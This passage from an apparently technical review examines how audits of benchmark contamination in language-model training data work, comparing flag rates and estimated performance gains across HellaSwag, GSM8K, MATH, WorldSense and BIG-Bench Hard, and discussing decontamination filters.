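The premise can also fail when a metric happens to pick out easy items, because it will produce a high EPG whether or not those items leaked. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* that measuring contamination requires understanding how difficult the individual items are. Singh and colleagues' z-score does not correct for difficulty.

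Singh and colleagues reply that auditors should use the method only to compare metrics that plausibly detect contamination. They add that a metric that merely finds easy items would be unlikely to do well across many benchmarks. The consistent results of the longest match support that reply for the choice of metric. The reply is weaker for the choice of threshold, because they select a new threshold for each model and benchmark, so one that fits a benchmark's easy items doesn't need to work on any other.

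*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* also tests the threshold rule in its simulations, in which the model had seen 30% of the items in training. The paper uses the threshold with the highest z-score, removes the items above it and compares the model's score on the remaining items with that of a twin model that had seen none of the inserted items. The table gives the typical error in points.

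| Contaminated items | Error without any correction | Error with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, chosen at random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| MMLU, chosen at random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| MMLU, chosen at random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| MMLU, easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| MMLU, hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| PIQA, chosen at random, 1 copy | 0.9 | 9.5 |
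| PIQA, chosen at random, 64 or 256 copies | 5.3 | 6.5 |

The rule worked well on MMLU when the model had seen random items many times. With a single copy, it made the estimate much less accurate than the uncorrected score, and on PIQA it made the estimate worse at every level of repetition. In most settings it marked about 60% of the items as contaminated, twice the true share. For easy and hard MMLU items, it marked about 32%, close to the true share, but the estimate was still wrong because removing those items left a clean subset that was harder or easier than the whole benchmark.

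The simulations test the n-gram metrics only indirectly, because they used a score based on the probability the model assigns to the item's text, including the answer. Items that score as familiar are probably also items the model tends to get right, so this score is more likely than an n-gram search to pick out easy ones. But the search for the highest z-score is the same in both cases, and it can turn a weak relation between score and difficulty into a large estimate of inflation.

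Singh and colleagues advise auditors to publish the threshold and flag rate along with the EPG, and to read the flagged items where they can. Retraining a model without the flagged items would be a more direct test, but they expect a small model would not be an adequate substitute for the original, because the effect of contamination changes with model size.

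## HellaSwag: one benchmark, flag rates from near 0% to 85%

Meta's audit of Llama 3 flagged 85% of HellaSwag and put the estimated performance gain (EPG) at 14 to 15 points. Other audits of the same 10,042 items flagged 12%, 8%, 1.5% or practically none. Differences in method explain most of this spread. It is less clear how much of the 85% was flagged falsely, because HellaSwag's ordinary wording can match unrelated pages, but some of its text really is on the web.

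*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can predict what happens next in an everyday scene. Each item has a short context and four possible endings. One context begins "A bearded man is seen speaking to the camera and making several faces". In the right ending he "holds up a razor and begins shaving his face", while one of the wrong endings has him "eating food on a ladder while still speaking".

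The contexts come from captions that people wrote for short videos and from articles on the how-to site WikiHow. The right ending is the text that came next. An early version of GPT wrote the wrong endings. The researchers trained another model, BERT, to pick out machine-written endings, replaced the ones it spotted with harder ones, and repeated this. Paid workers then removed wrong endings that seemed realistic. People chose the right ending 95.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the best model of 2019.

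Because the correct ending is the original text, a WikiHow page can contain the answer even if nobody has copied the benchmark. Developers normally use the validation set, which has roughly 10,000 items, about 6,800 from WikiHow and 3,200 from the videos. Machine-written endings average 41 tokens for the WikiHow items and 13 for the video items. Developers usually score both groups by likelihood.

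### Why the flag rates differ

The table compares OpenAI's audit of GPT-3 and Meta's audits in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* with two audits by outside researchers. For *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) searched web pages for the items because they had no access to the developers' private corpora. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website, applies the infini-gram mini check to eight corpora.

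| Audit | What counts as a flag | Text searched for | Where | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | any shared run of 13 words | item | GPT-3's corpus | 1.5% (152 items) |
| *Llama 2* | matches of at least 10 to 50 tokens cover 80% of the tokens | item as the model receives it | Llama 2's corpus | 8.4% |
| Li and colleagues | a web page has similar wording throughout | context and right ending | pages in Common Crawl | 12.4% |
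| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 8-token matches cover more than a tuned share of the tokens | item | Llama 3's corpus | 85% |
| *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* | 80% of the 50-character strings match | context only | the Pile, DCLM-baseline and six Common Crawl releases | 0.0% to 0.1% |

The choice of corpus can't explain the whole spread. The monitor found 0.0% of HellaSwag in the Pile, but Singh and colleagues found substantial overlap in the same corpus using 8-token matches. They also measured a significant gain on HellaSwag for all three Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile.

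The flag rate depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues report that Llama 2's developers flagged 848 items at a threshold of 80%. Singh and colleagues report flag rates between 15% and 26% for HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU at a threshold of 20%. Llama 3's developers don't state their threshold, but Singh and colleagues used thresholds between 0.17 and 0.26 for HellaSwag.

Match length also affects the flag rate. GPT-3's rule flagged an item for a single 13-word match anywhere in it, yet flagged only 1.5% of the benchmark. Thirteen words are about 18 tokens, more than twice the length the Llama 3 check required. GPT-3's corpus was also about 30 times smaller, and an earlier filter had already removed many 13-word matches from the shorter documents.

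The monitor's rate is near zero partly because it searches for text that leaves out the endings, and because its 80% threshold can miss a WikiHow context even when the page is in the corpus. For example, one context joins the title of an article about homework excuses to a step headed "Blame technology" and the first two sentences of that step. The title and the step are separate on the website, so any 50-character string that spans the join matches nothing. Only about three quarters of the strings in this context could match the original page, too few to reach the threshold.

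A copy of the benchmark would keep the parts together and match almost completely, so such copies must be rare in the eight corpora. The video contexts are also continuous text, which makes the monitor's result much better evidence that they are absent than that the WikiHow pages are absent.

### Common phrases in short text

A low threshold makes false flags likely on the video items. The bearded-man context and its correct ending total 25 words. If each word is one token, a single 8-token match covers 32% of the item, more than any of the thresholds Singh and colleagues used for HellaSwag. An unrelated page containing "man is seen speaking to the camera and" would be enough to flag it. A WikiHow item of 100 tokens needs three or four separate matches to reach 25%, but ordinary instructions could easily match that often in a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

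WikiHow pages alone can't explain Llama 3's flag rate. Even if the check correctly flagged all 6,800 WikiHow items, it must also have flagged about 1,700 of the 3,200 video items to reach 85%. Most of those video flags are probably false. Copies of the benchmark could also have caused them, but a complete copy would have led the check to flag every item, and the monitor found almost no video contexts in its corpora. Many of the WikiHow flags may be false too, since those items consist of similarly plain prose.

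Random false flags alone don't explain the gain, however, because on an uncontaminated benchmark they would give an EPG of about zero. Llama 3's estimates were 14.8 points for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models and 14.3 for the 405-billion one. At a flag rate of 85%, even the lowest estimate implies a gap between flagged and clean items of

14.3 / 0.85 ≈ 17 points

A difference in difficulty could produce this gap without any contamination. If the flagged items were 17 points easier, the selection term would account for nearly all of the EPG.

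In a separate test, Llama 3 70B scored about 86% on HellaSwag. An EPG of 14.8 implies roughly 72% on the clean subset and 89% on the flagged items. The clean subset consists of the 1,500 or so items that overlap least with a very large corpus of web text, so their wording must be unusual. Some may contain mistakes. One video caption, for example, has a man who "takes an knife". A mistake like this in a correct ending would break up matches with the corpus, making the item less likely to be flagged. It would also make the ending less probable, and so make the item harder under likelihood scoring.

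The mix of videos and WikiHow articles could also contribute to the gap. If all the clean items were video items, the mix alone could create the gap only if the model scored more than 20 points higher on WikiHow items than on video items. Zellers and colleagues found no difference that large. People scored 96.5% on WikiHow and 94.0% on videos, while BERT scored 45.0% and 51.7%. BERT is a poor guide to Llama 3, though, especially since the researchers had used BERT to select the wrong endings.

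The gain was also nearly the same for all three Llama 3 models. As with PIQA, a stable difference in difficulty explains this more easily than memorisation does.

### WikiHow pages on the web

Some HellaSwag items are nevertheless on the web with their answers. Li and colleagues searched Bing for each context joined to its right ending. When Bing returned a similar page, they checked whether Common Crawl had indexed it, then compared the texts with a measure that tolerates inserted phrases and different word forms. They flagged 1,247 items, and for 1,201 of these the page contained both the context and the right ending. Such a match is much harder to attribute to stock phrases than an 8-token match is.

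The true number of exposed items may be higher. Bing found only 1,690 of the items online, although about 6,800 came from WikiHow, and search engines limit the length of a query. But a page in Common Crawl isn't necessarily in a given model's training data. Li and colleagues also describe their 8.3% figure in two ways. In one place it is the share of items they found in the period relevant to Llama 2, which is close to the 8.4% in Meta's audit. Elsewhere it is the *increase* in contamination after that period, which would make the earlier rate only about 4%, roughly half of Meta's figure.

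The evidence that exposure raised scores is inconsistent. In the main results, Llama 2 70B scored 84.6% on items found with their correct endings and 77.3% on clean items, a gap of 7.3 points. Ten of the 15 models did better on such items, and five did worse. But the scores of the seven base Llama models (those without chat training) all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 110. If they are based on 110 flagged items, the standard error is nearly four points.

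An appendix gives different scores for the same seven models, apparently based on 663 flagged items. Six of the seven did worse on those items than on clean ones, with Llama 2 70B scoring about 1.5 points lower. The chat versions of Llama 2 did about 8 points better on the flagged items. They were trained on the same web text as the base versions, so it is hard to see why memorised pages would help only the chat versions.

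Li and colleagues also compare their results with gains from Meta's audit of Llama 2, which they report as 7.42 points on HellaSwag and 9.80 on MMLU humanities. These numbers appear to be Z values rather than points, because 9.80 matches the Z value for Llama 2 70B on the dirty MMLU humanities items. If 7.42 is also a Z value, the model scored roughly 8 to 10 points higher than expected on HellaSwag's 848 dirty items.

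That is good evidence that real exposure helped, since matches had to cover at least 80% of each of these items. The items may also have been easier, but *Llama 2* reports a greater benefit for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion one, as we would expect from memorisation. The effect on the overall score was small because only one item in twelve was dirty. At this threshold, Singh and colleagues put the EPG for HellaSwag and MMLU between 0.9 and 1.8 points.

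Exposure on the scale that Li and colleagues found can't explain Llama 3's 14 points either. If 12% of the items leaked and the model would otherwise have scored 72% on them, answering all of them correctly would raise its overall score by only 3.4 points. For leakage to explain the full EPG, practically every WikiHow page would have to be in the corpus and raise the score on its items by at least 21 points. So large an effect seems unlikely from pages scattered through a long training run. When Bordt and colleagues deliberately trained a model on HellaSwag items four times each, only about 2 points of the gain remained after further training.

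*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes an experiment in which the developers trained the finished models for another hundred steps on web extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training set. They had kept these extracts out of the original training data. Accuracy on the validation set reached 89.6% for Gemini Pro and 96.0% for the larger Gemini Ultra. The reported scores without the extra training were 84.7% and 87.8%.

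The differences of 4.9 and 8.2 points are only rough estimates of the web extracts' effect, because the prompt contained one worked example in the tests after the extra training but ten in the reported tests. GPT-4 scored 92.3% with one example and 95.3% with ten. If extra examples help Gemini in the same way, the true effect was larger than these differences.

The experiment confirms that source text for HellaSwag is on the web and that training on it raises scores. But the extracts matched HellaSwag's training set, not the validation items used to test the models. The models may have learned how WikiHow articles usually continue, or picked up facts from related passages, so a gain on HellaSwag doesn't require exposure to the test items. The models also saw the extracts in a short burst at the end of training, with no later text to make them forget what they had learned.

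### Fragments of the right ending

Items the model has never seen could also produce a gain if, as Singh and colleagues suggest, unrelated matches make the right answer more probable. One HellaSwag item describes a man with a pocket knife who takes "a small stone from the flowing river", a phrase that might also appear in a novel or a travel blog. A model trained on that text might choose the right ending without having seen the item.

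A small change can be enough because the probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model assigns a wrong ending ten times the probability of the right one. If unrelated text doubles the probability of five tokens in the right ending, that ending becomes 2⁵ = 32 times as probable, and the model now chooses it.

Two of their results support this idea. On HellaSwag, the average highest z-score was 12.6 for the n-gram share and the token share, which add up scattered matches, and 10.3 for the longest match. If copied pages were the main cause, a long unbroken match should have predicted a gain at least as well as several short ones.

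Singh and colleagues also separated matches by their position in the item. Matches confined to the correct ending were better at identifying items on which the model had an advantage. A copied page would usually produce a match that runs from the context into the ending, so this result favours text fragments over copied pages as the explanation. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and formatting differences could sometimes break a genuine match where the context meets the ending.

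Neither result separates the effect of fragments from a difference in difficulty. Any model that has learned ordinary English assigns a higher probability to right endings made of common phrases, even if it never saw the pages that triggered the flag. Zellers and colleagues sampled the wrong endings at random from a model's predictions, because choosing the most probable text would have favoured common words. A right ending in everyday language may therefore also stand out from wrong endings with odder wording.

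Llama 3's EPG was also high on PIQA, but that doesn't show whether leaked source pages or common fragments explain the gain on HellaSwag. PIQA also draws on a how-to website and uses likelihood scoring, so we would expect a gain on both benchmarks from either cause.

A flag caused by an unrelated fragment is false, because the item wasn't in the training data. Singh and colleagues suggest that such matches may instead reveal a weakness of likelihood scoring. Removing the matching pages from the corpus would be a poor remedy, since a lot of ordinary English would go with them.

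### Comparing scores without searching for text

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) avoid the problem of matching strings by comparing only scores. They define contamination as benchmark performance that doesn't carry over to similar tests, whatever its cause. For HellaSwag, they had GPT-4 Turbo write new items in the same style, then tested 20 reference models on both sets.

The researchers used these scores to fit a curve that converts a result on the new items into an expected result on HellaSwag. The curve corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two sets. A model that scores well above its expected HellaSwag result has an advantage that doesn't extend to new items. The researchers checked the method on four benchmarks, including HellaSwag, using models they had deliberately trained on test items, and the estimates closely matched the true effects.

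The estimated advantage on HellaSwag was 6.5 points for Yi-34B, 3.4 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, 3.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.9 for Llama 3 70B. The Llama 3 70B estimate was not significant after correction for the number of tests. It is a fifth of Meta's estimate of 14.8 points, though Meta audited a slightly later release.

The difference in difficulty between flagged and clean items should have little effect on ConStat, because it doesn't divide the benchmark into those groups. Common fragments should also matter less, since they would help on new items in everyday English too. The low estimate for Llama 3 70B is what we would expect if most of its EPG came from difficulty or fragments. The larger estimate for Yi-34B is better evidence of exposure to the items or to closely related text.

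The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase the existing items. None of the reference models had a significant advantage on the original wording. If a model had memorised the right endings word for word and the others hadn't, this comparison should have shown it.

Both comparisons are seriously limited for a benchmark drawn from WikiHow because, as Dekoninck and colleagues point out, ConStat measures contamination relative to the reference models. If those models had all trained on the same WikiHow pages, the fitted curve would already include their shared advantage. The method can therefore show that Llama 3 70B gained little more from exposure than its peers did, but not that they all gained little.

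Gemini's scores give some idea of how large a shared advantage could be. If exposure had raised Llama 3 70B from 72% to 86%, models trained without the relevant pages would probably score well below 86% unless they were much more capable. But Gemini Pro and Ultra reached 84.7% and 87.8% before the extra training, in results that Google describes as decontaminated. Google may have missed some pages, and the models differ in other ways. Even so, a modest benefit from exposure and an unusually hard clean subset explain the scores better than 14 points of inflation would.

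## Templated mathematics and reasoning sets

HellaSwag's items match unrelated pages because they are written in ordinary prose. Mathematics and reasoning benchmarks often have the same problem, and many of their items also share wording with one another.

GSM8K's school word problems are short stories about shopping, baking or crafts, and they contain phrases that also appear on other pages about those subjects. Singh and colleagues give "to make every square inch of the" and "a mosaic with chips of" as examples of fragments that raise the contamination score without meaning much. MATH, a set of competition problems, has fewer stories and more instructions about the form of the answer. One of these, "Express your answer as a common fraction", also appears outside mathematical sources, and Anand counted it 1,225 times in DCLM-baseline, a collection of filtered web text. In WorldSense, which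 tests reasoning about the order of objects, a program writes every item by filling slots, so a great many items share phrases such as "is to the left of the red ball".

### Fragments of a word problem

Take an invented problem in the style of GSM8K, and again count each word or number as one token:

*Nina is making a patchwork quilt for her grandmother's birthday. She needs 14 scraps of fabric to cover every square foot of the quilt and has 90 scraps that were left over from last year's sewing project. How many more does she need to buy to finish 12 square feet?*

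The problem has 50 tokens. Suppose it isn't in the corpus, but four unrelated pages each contain a piece of it:

- a craft blog has "is making a patchwork quilt for her grandmother's birthday" (9 tokens)
- an upholstery guide has "fabric to cover every square foot of the" (8 tokens)
- a classified advertisement has "that were left over from last year's sewing project" (9 tokens)
- a forum thread about sticker albums has "how many more does she need to buy to finish" (10 tokens)

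Together, the matching fragments cover 36 of the 50 tokens, a token share of 0.72. The longest single match covers only 10, or 0.20. A leaked copy with only Nina's name changed would score 0.98 on both metrics, so the gap between a leaked copy and a coincidental match is much wider when measured by longest match. No fragment contains any of the three numbers, so the fragments would not help a model reach the answer, 78.

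Most accidental matches with GSM8K are short because names and numbers break up matches in word problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT models to generate 11 million questions in the style of GSM8K, then compared them with the GSM8K test set. Only 22 of the questions shared a 13-gram with the test set, but about 38,000 shared an 8-gram, roughly 1,700 times as many. A few of these matches may be traces of a leak, since GPT-3.5 could have been trained on the test set.

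Like the baker problem, the quilt problem would still be flagged, because the thresholds Singh and colleagues selected for the longest match on GSM8K lie between 0.10 and 0.12. At 0.10, a single 8-token match flags any problem shorter than 80 tokens, while a longer problem needs a longer match, so long problems are more likely to end up in the clean subset. If they are also harder, as the results for GPT-3.5 suggest, the metric will show a gain on GSM8K even when nothing has leaked.

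### Flags from text older than the benchmark

With the loosest settings they tried, Singh and colleagues flagged up to about 90% of GSM8K, MATH and MBPP items as appearing in the Pile, but found no significant gain for the Pythia models. The scores alone can't show whether the flags were false or the models were too weak to benefit from a leak.

The evidence is better for GSM8K and MBPP. According to *Infini-gram mini*, the Pile's text ends in 2020, and both benchmarks appeared in 2021. The Pile can't contain the finished items, so practically every flag on them must be false, except where a writer reused an older problem. The two benchmarks therefore work as a control made of items known to be unseen, and a loose 8-token rule fails it badly. MATH also dates from 2021, but its problems come from competitions, many held years earlier, so the Pile may well contain some of them.

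On these benchmarks, only the Llama 1 models, whose corpus is newer, showed gains that the longest match alone detected. These gains were significant for all four models on GSM8K and MBPP, and for three of the four on MATH. The MATH result is firmer for the two larger models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the EPG barely rose as the threshold fell, and it was significant at only one point.

These gains might come from real exposure, which benefits larger models more, or from the length difference described above. Pythia's lack of a gain is consistent with both explanations, because a model that solves few of the problems has little score for exposure to inflate and little room to score differently on easy and hard problems.

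### Two audits with opposite results

Later audits of Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 models differ on which mathematics benchmark is more contaminated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses 8-token matches and a tuned threshold. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) uses an any-match rule with 13-grams, apparently counted in tokens. The last column gives the share of items that *Infini-gram mini* classed as dirty across the Pile, DCLM-baseline and two web crawls from 2025.

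| Benchmark | Flag rate, Llama 3 | EPG for the 8B, 70B and 405B models | Flag rate, Qwen2 | EPG for the 7B and 72B models | Nearly complete matches in four public corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0, 0.1, 1.3 | 0.7% | 0.1, 0.4 | 0–5.5% |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0, −0.1, −0.2 | 31.7% | −4.7, −5.6 | 0.6–7.8% (500 problems) |
| MBPP | no usable estimate | – | 29.6% | −1.8, 0.5 | 0–1.4% |
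| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1, −0.4, 3.9 | – | – | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0, 36.0, 41.0 | – | – | 0–1.4% |

The difference in matching rules explains the reversal between GSM8K and MATH. The names and numbers in GSM8K problems make an accidental 13-token match rare, while a formula or standard wording can easily produce one in MATH. Llama 3's rule adds up shorter matches, which are common in GSM8K. They also occur in MATH, and low thresholds flagged a large part of it. But flagging at those thresholds showed no performance gain, and Meta's developers chose the threshold by the size of that gain. The 1% in the table results from that choice and doesn't measure how much of MATH was in the corpus.

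Llama 3's flat results on GSM8K don't rule out contamination either. Meta measured the share of tokens that matched, and for the Llama 1 models that metric missed gains that the longest match detected. The largest model's 1.3-point gain could also be due to chance, because GSM8K's test set has only about 1,300 problems. That leaves fewer than 800 in the clean subset and a standard error of roughly one point.

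Alibaba's developers judged that most of their flags were false and came from equations and code snippets too common to help with any particular problem. The filter they applied before training gives some support to this. It removed any training sequence whose longest common subsequence with a test item was at least 13 tokens long and at least 60% as long as the shorter text. (A common subsequence consists of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.) Any sequence that shares a 13-gram with a test item meets the 13-token condition. If the filter worked as described, every flagged sequence that survived it must therefore have failed the 60% condition, so it can't have contained a nearly complete copy of the item.

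The developers write that they added this condition because plain n-gram matching had a high rate of false *negatives*. They attribute this to the many common expressions in mathematics and code, but those would produce false positives.

Qwen2's results on MATH also bear on whether false flags fall on hard items. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% on the whole benchmark and 74.6% on the clean subset, which implies about 57% on the flagged problems. The same calculation for the 7-billion-parameter model gives about 43% on the flagged problems, compared with 57.6% on the clean ones. Gaps of 18 and 15 points are far too large to be chance on a test set of 5,000 problems. Problem length could explain part of the gap under an any-match rule, and the flagged problems may also come from harder branches of mathematics.

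The developers describe the models' performance as consistent between the original and clean sets. On MATH, however, the models score higher on the clean set, whereas contamination would inflate scores on the original set. Such a large difference in difficulty between the sets could also hide a moderate leak.

### Real copies among the flags

Singh and colleagues point to one GSM8K problem as a probable true positive. It asks how many wheels Henry will have left from a box of 650 after assembling 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The longest match in the Llama 1 corpus is "cars and 73 motorcycles", but the number of cars there is different. The 33- and 65-billion-parameter models solved the problem, and the two smaller ones failed.

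The match has only four words but meets the 8-token minimum because the tokenizer splits numbers and longer words into pieces. Singh and colleagues think such a specific string is unlikely to match by accident, and 73 motorcycles are a rarer subject than a mosaic. But the number of cars is different, and the match ends with the sentence, so the page can't be a copy of the problem with one number changed. It might be an adapted version of the problem or a police report about seized vehicles.

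The models' answers add little evidence of contamination, because larger models solve more problems anyway. The item's contamination score of 0.115 exceeds the thresholds for the two larger models (0.10 and 0.11) but not the threshold for the two smaller ones (0.12). Since each threshold depends on that model's own answers, the agreement between flags and correct answers is not independent evidence. Singh and colleagues warn that it is hard to judge a single string.

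Strict searches do find genuine copies. The matches that *Infini-gram mini* counts include GSM8K problems that other benchmarks or online quizzes have reused. A language model sorted the matches from all 24 of the paper's benchmarks and classed only 1% to 3% as coincidences, mostly on very short questions. GSM8K had nearly complete matches for 0.2% of its questions in DCLM-baseline, whose text ends in 2022, and for 5.5% in a crawl from January 2025. In the next crawl searched, the share was only 0.8%, so the result depends a good deal on which pages a crawl includes.

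The evidence of exposure is much stronger for MATH. Anand ran completion tests on MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems, and also searched OLMo 2's full training corpus for a run of words from the middle of each problem. Taking the words from the middle avoids most stock endings.

| Length of the run | Problems long enough | Found in OLMo 2's corpus | Found in DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 346 | 183 (52.9%) | 8.1% |
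| 25 words | 219 | 77 (35.2%) | 6.8% |

The 25-word matches can't be due to chance, because they are well over 23 tokens long, the length at which Merrill and colleagues expected accidental matches to be rare. A 15-word match, at about 20 tokens, could more easily be a standard formulation. Most of the matches come from the part of the corpus that developers had collected for its mathematics. Ordinary web text in DCLM-baseline accounts for only a small share, so a search of web crawls alone would have missed most of them.

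Some long matches could come from MATH's own training problems, which developers may legitimately use and which sometimes closely resemble the test problems. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) found 228 test questions that share a 20-gram with the training portion and 167 test solutions that share a 30-gram with it. But 228 questions are less than 5% of the test set, so they can explain only a fraction of the 35%. The rest are probably real copies of the problems, though matching text from the middle of a question doesn't establish that the answer was copied too.

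The similar MATH flag rates for OLMo 2 (35%) and Qwen2 (32%) are evidence for different things. The OLMo 2 figure comes from long matching runs in an unfiltered search, while the Qwen2 figure comes from shorter runs in a corpus from which the developers had already tried to remove close copies. MATH contains both leaked problems and a lot of stock mathematical language, and either could produce a flag rate near one third.

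The exact matches that Riddell and colleagues found for MBPP solutions are similarly ambiguous, because programmers could have written the simplest solutions independently.

### WorldSense

*WorldSense* (Benchekroun, Dervishi and colleagues, 2023) is a cleaner case because its items follow a known procedure. A program first generates an abstract arrangement of entities, a list of relations between them and a question. It then turns these into English with one of 18 "skins", which supply the nouns and the relations, such as "left" and "right" or "before" and "after". The benchmark has about 90,000 problems of three types. The model has to say whether a statement about the arrangement is true, whether a description is possible, or which of three options is correct, one of which is that the description doesn't settle the question.

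One 51-word sample problem opens with "There are 3 objects arranged in a line", gives the positions of a bag, a box and a table, and presents a statement about two of them to be judged true or false. It ends with "Only respond TRUE or FALSE without any explanation". If the corpus contains one other problem of this type, about different objects, the opening gives a 9-word match and the ending an 11-word match. The token share is then 20/51, or 0.39, and the longest match is 11/51, or 0.22.

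Alibaba's filter would handle such a template even worse. Changing every object and reversing every direction in the sample problem alters only 9 of its 51 words. The other 42 (82%) stay in the same order, well above the filter's 60% threshold.

The design of WorldSense makes it unlikely that matches of this kind reveal answers. Benchekroun and colleagues generated problems in sets that share a description and differ only in the question, so that every possible answer is equally common. A model that recognises only the description or only the question can do no better than guess.

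Llama 3's results fit false flags better than leaked answers. The smallest model scored about 4 points lower on flagged problems than on clean ones, and the largest scored about 5 points higher. The resulting EPGs of −3.1 and 3.9 are too large to be noise, even allowing for the similarity between items, because with some 24,000 clean items the standard error is only about 0.3 points. Leaked answers should not have made the smallest model worse. More likely, fixed instructions led the check to flag some problem types or skins much more often than others, and which of these are hard varies by model.

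A model could still benefit from exposure to the template by learning the underlying skill. When Benchekroun and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on new problems from the same generator, scores rose substantially, including on some kinds of problem absent from the training set, and the models showed little sign of having memorised the training problems. Such learning could explain some of the largest Llama 3 model's gain, but only if its corpus contained a good number of these problems. WorldSense appeared only eight months before Meta's report on Llama 3, and Benchekroun and colleagues wrote its problems from scratch to avoid text that was already online.

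### BIG-Bench Hard

On BIG-Bench Hard, Meta's audit flagged 95% of items and estimated that contamination raised scores by 26 to 41 points. If the 41-point estimate were right, nearly half of the largest model's score of 85.9% would have come from contamination.

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains how researchers reduced it to the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, mainly by keeping those on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. Some are conventional language tasks, such as working out dates, and others are more algorithmic, such as evaluating logical expressions. Many have their own template. An example of the Navigate task in *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (2024) begins with "If you follow these instructions, will you return to the starting point?" and then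 lists three short moves. The question is 12 of the item's 20 words. If every Navigate item opens with it, one web page that quotes it is enough to flag them all.

Flags on this benchmark may therefore cover whole tasks at once. According to *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), most of the tasks have 250 items, and there are 27 tasks if variants count separately. A clean subset of five per cent would have about 300 items, little more than a single task. If most of those items come from one unusually hard task, the clean subset will score very low whether or not anything leaked.

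A simple calculation comes close to Meta's figures without assuming any contamination. If a benchmark has 20 tasks of 250 items each, and a model scores 88% on 19 tasks that the check flags and 45% on one that it doesn't, the overall score is 85.9%, the flag rate is 95% and the EPG is 40.9 points.

Differences between tasks can be that large. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) includes one set of results with accuracy of 32.4% on sorting words alphabetically, 62.0% on recognising geometric shapes, 77.5% on spotting sarcasm and 83.2% on closing brackets in the right order. Under another test condition, word sorting rose to 97.2% and sarcasm fell to 31.5%. One difficult task could therefore explain the 43-point gap in Llama 3's result, but these results don't show which task it was. Word sorting is a plausible candidate, because a long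 list of unrelated words has little in common with any web page.

Llama 3's clean scores fit this explanation. Subtracting the EPGs from the overall scores in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* leaves about 38% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% for the 70-billion and 45% for the 405-billion. On the flagged items, the same models scored about 66%, 84% and 88%. The clean items seem to be of a type on which increasing model size helped little. The EPG grew with model size, as it would with memorisation, but it would also grow if larger models did better on most tasks and no better on one.

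The Pythia models provide the best evidence that flagged items in BIG-Bench Hard can show a gain without a leak. Singh and colleagues found a significant EPG for all three models, but BIG-Bench appeared in 2022 and the text of the Pile, on which the models were trained, ends in 2020. *Infini-gram mini* also found no nearly complete matches in the Pile for the 1,000 items it sampled. Some tasks may reuse older material, but copies of the finished items can't have caused the gain. Differences between tasks could have caused it, since even a weak model will do better on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%, than on tasks that require it to write out a sorted list.

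Pythia gained at most about 8 points, however, while the largest Llama 1 model gained 25 and the largest Llama 3 model gained 41. Differences in difficulty could well be larger for stronger models, which are far ahead on some tasks. But later corpora could also contain real copies. The public crawls from 2025 had nearly complete matches for only 1.4% of the sampled items, far too few to inflate a score by 41 points. Meta's private corpus may include sources that those crawls lack, though, such as code repositories. The models could also have learned the tasks from problems that used the same templates but were filled in differently.

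Breaking down the clean items by task would be the easiest way to test the explanation, but neither Meta nor Singh and colleagues do this. If the clean items came from many tasks, an auditor could compare flagged and clean items within each task and remove most of the difference in difficulty. If nearly all of them came from one or two tasks, the auditor couldn't make that comparison, and the EPG would estimate how hard those tasks are.

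## 2025 and 2026: rules that spare common wording and short items

Before training, developers also run the same overlap search used in audits, to delete documents that contain benchmark items. A false flag at this stage removes a document from the training data, whereas in an audit it removes an item from the clean subset and makes the estimated performance gain less precise.

A small error rate matters more in a filter than in an audit, because a filter is applied to every document in the corpus rather than to a few thousand benchmark items. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) still had 9.7 billion web documents for its open model of that name after removing duplicates. A rule that wrongly matched one document in a thousand would delete 9.7 million. Stock wording makes this worse, since one benchmark item with a common phrase can match every document that contains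 it.

*CIDR* (2026) is a dataset of industrial source code. Its developers deleted every file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution, which removed 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%). A single benchmark task, a PHP routine for splitting a list, accounted for 380 of them. The developers thought most of the 907 files were near-matches rather than copied solutions, but deleted them anyway because they cared more about catching leaks than about keeping files. The loss is small, but it falls on the most ordinary ways of writing code, which a model is supposed to learn.

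### Taking stock phrases out of the search

The simplest remedy is a list of exceptions. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the developers collected 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training set, and tried not to remove text for matching them. One entry is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", a set of multiple-choice options stripped of punctuation. Like GPT-3's cut-off for frequent 13-grams, the list can miss real contamination, because a test question that many websites have copied is also common.

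Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, removed stock wording from the benchmarks' side of the comparison instead. MixtureVitae is a training corpus of 211 billion tokens, mostly openly licensed text. Their scan works in four steps:

1. Convert the benchmark text to lower case and drop stop words, which are frequent function words such as "the" and "of".
2. Cut what remains into 13-grams, and use a set of patterns to filter out exam instructions and other boilerplate.
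3. Subtract every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training split, the portion that developers may legitimately train on.
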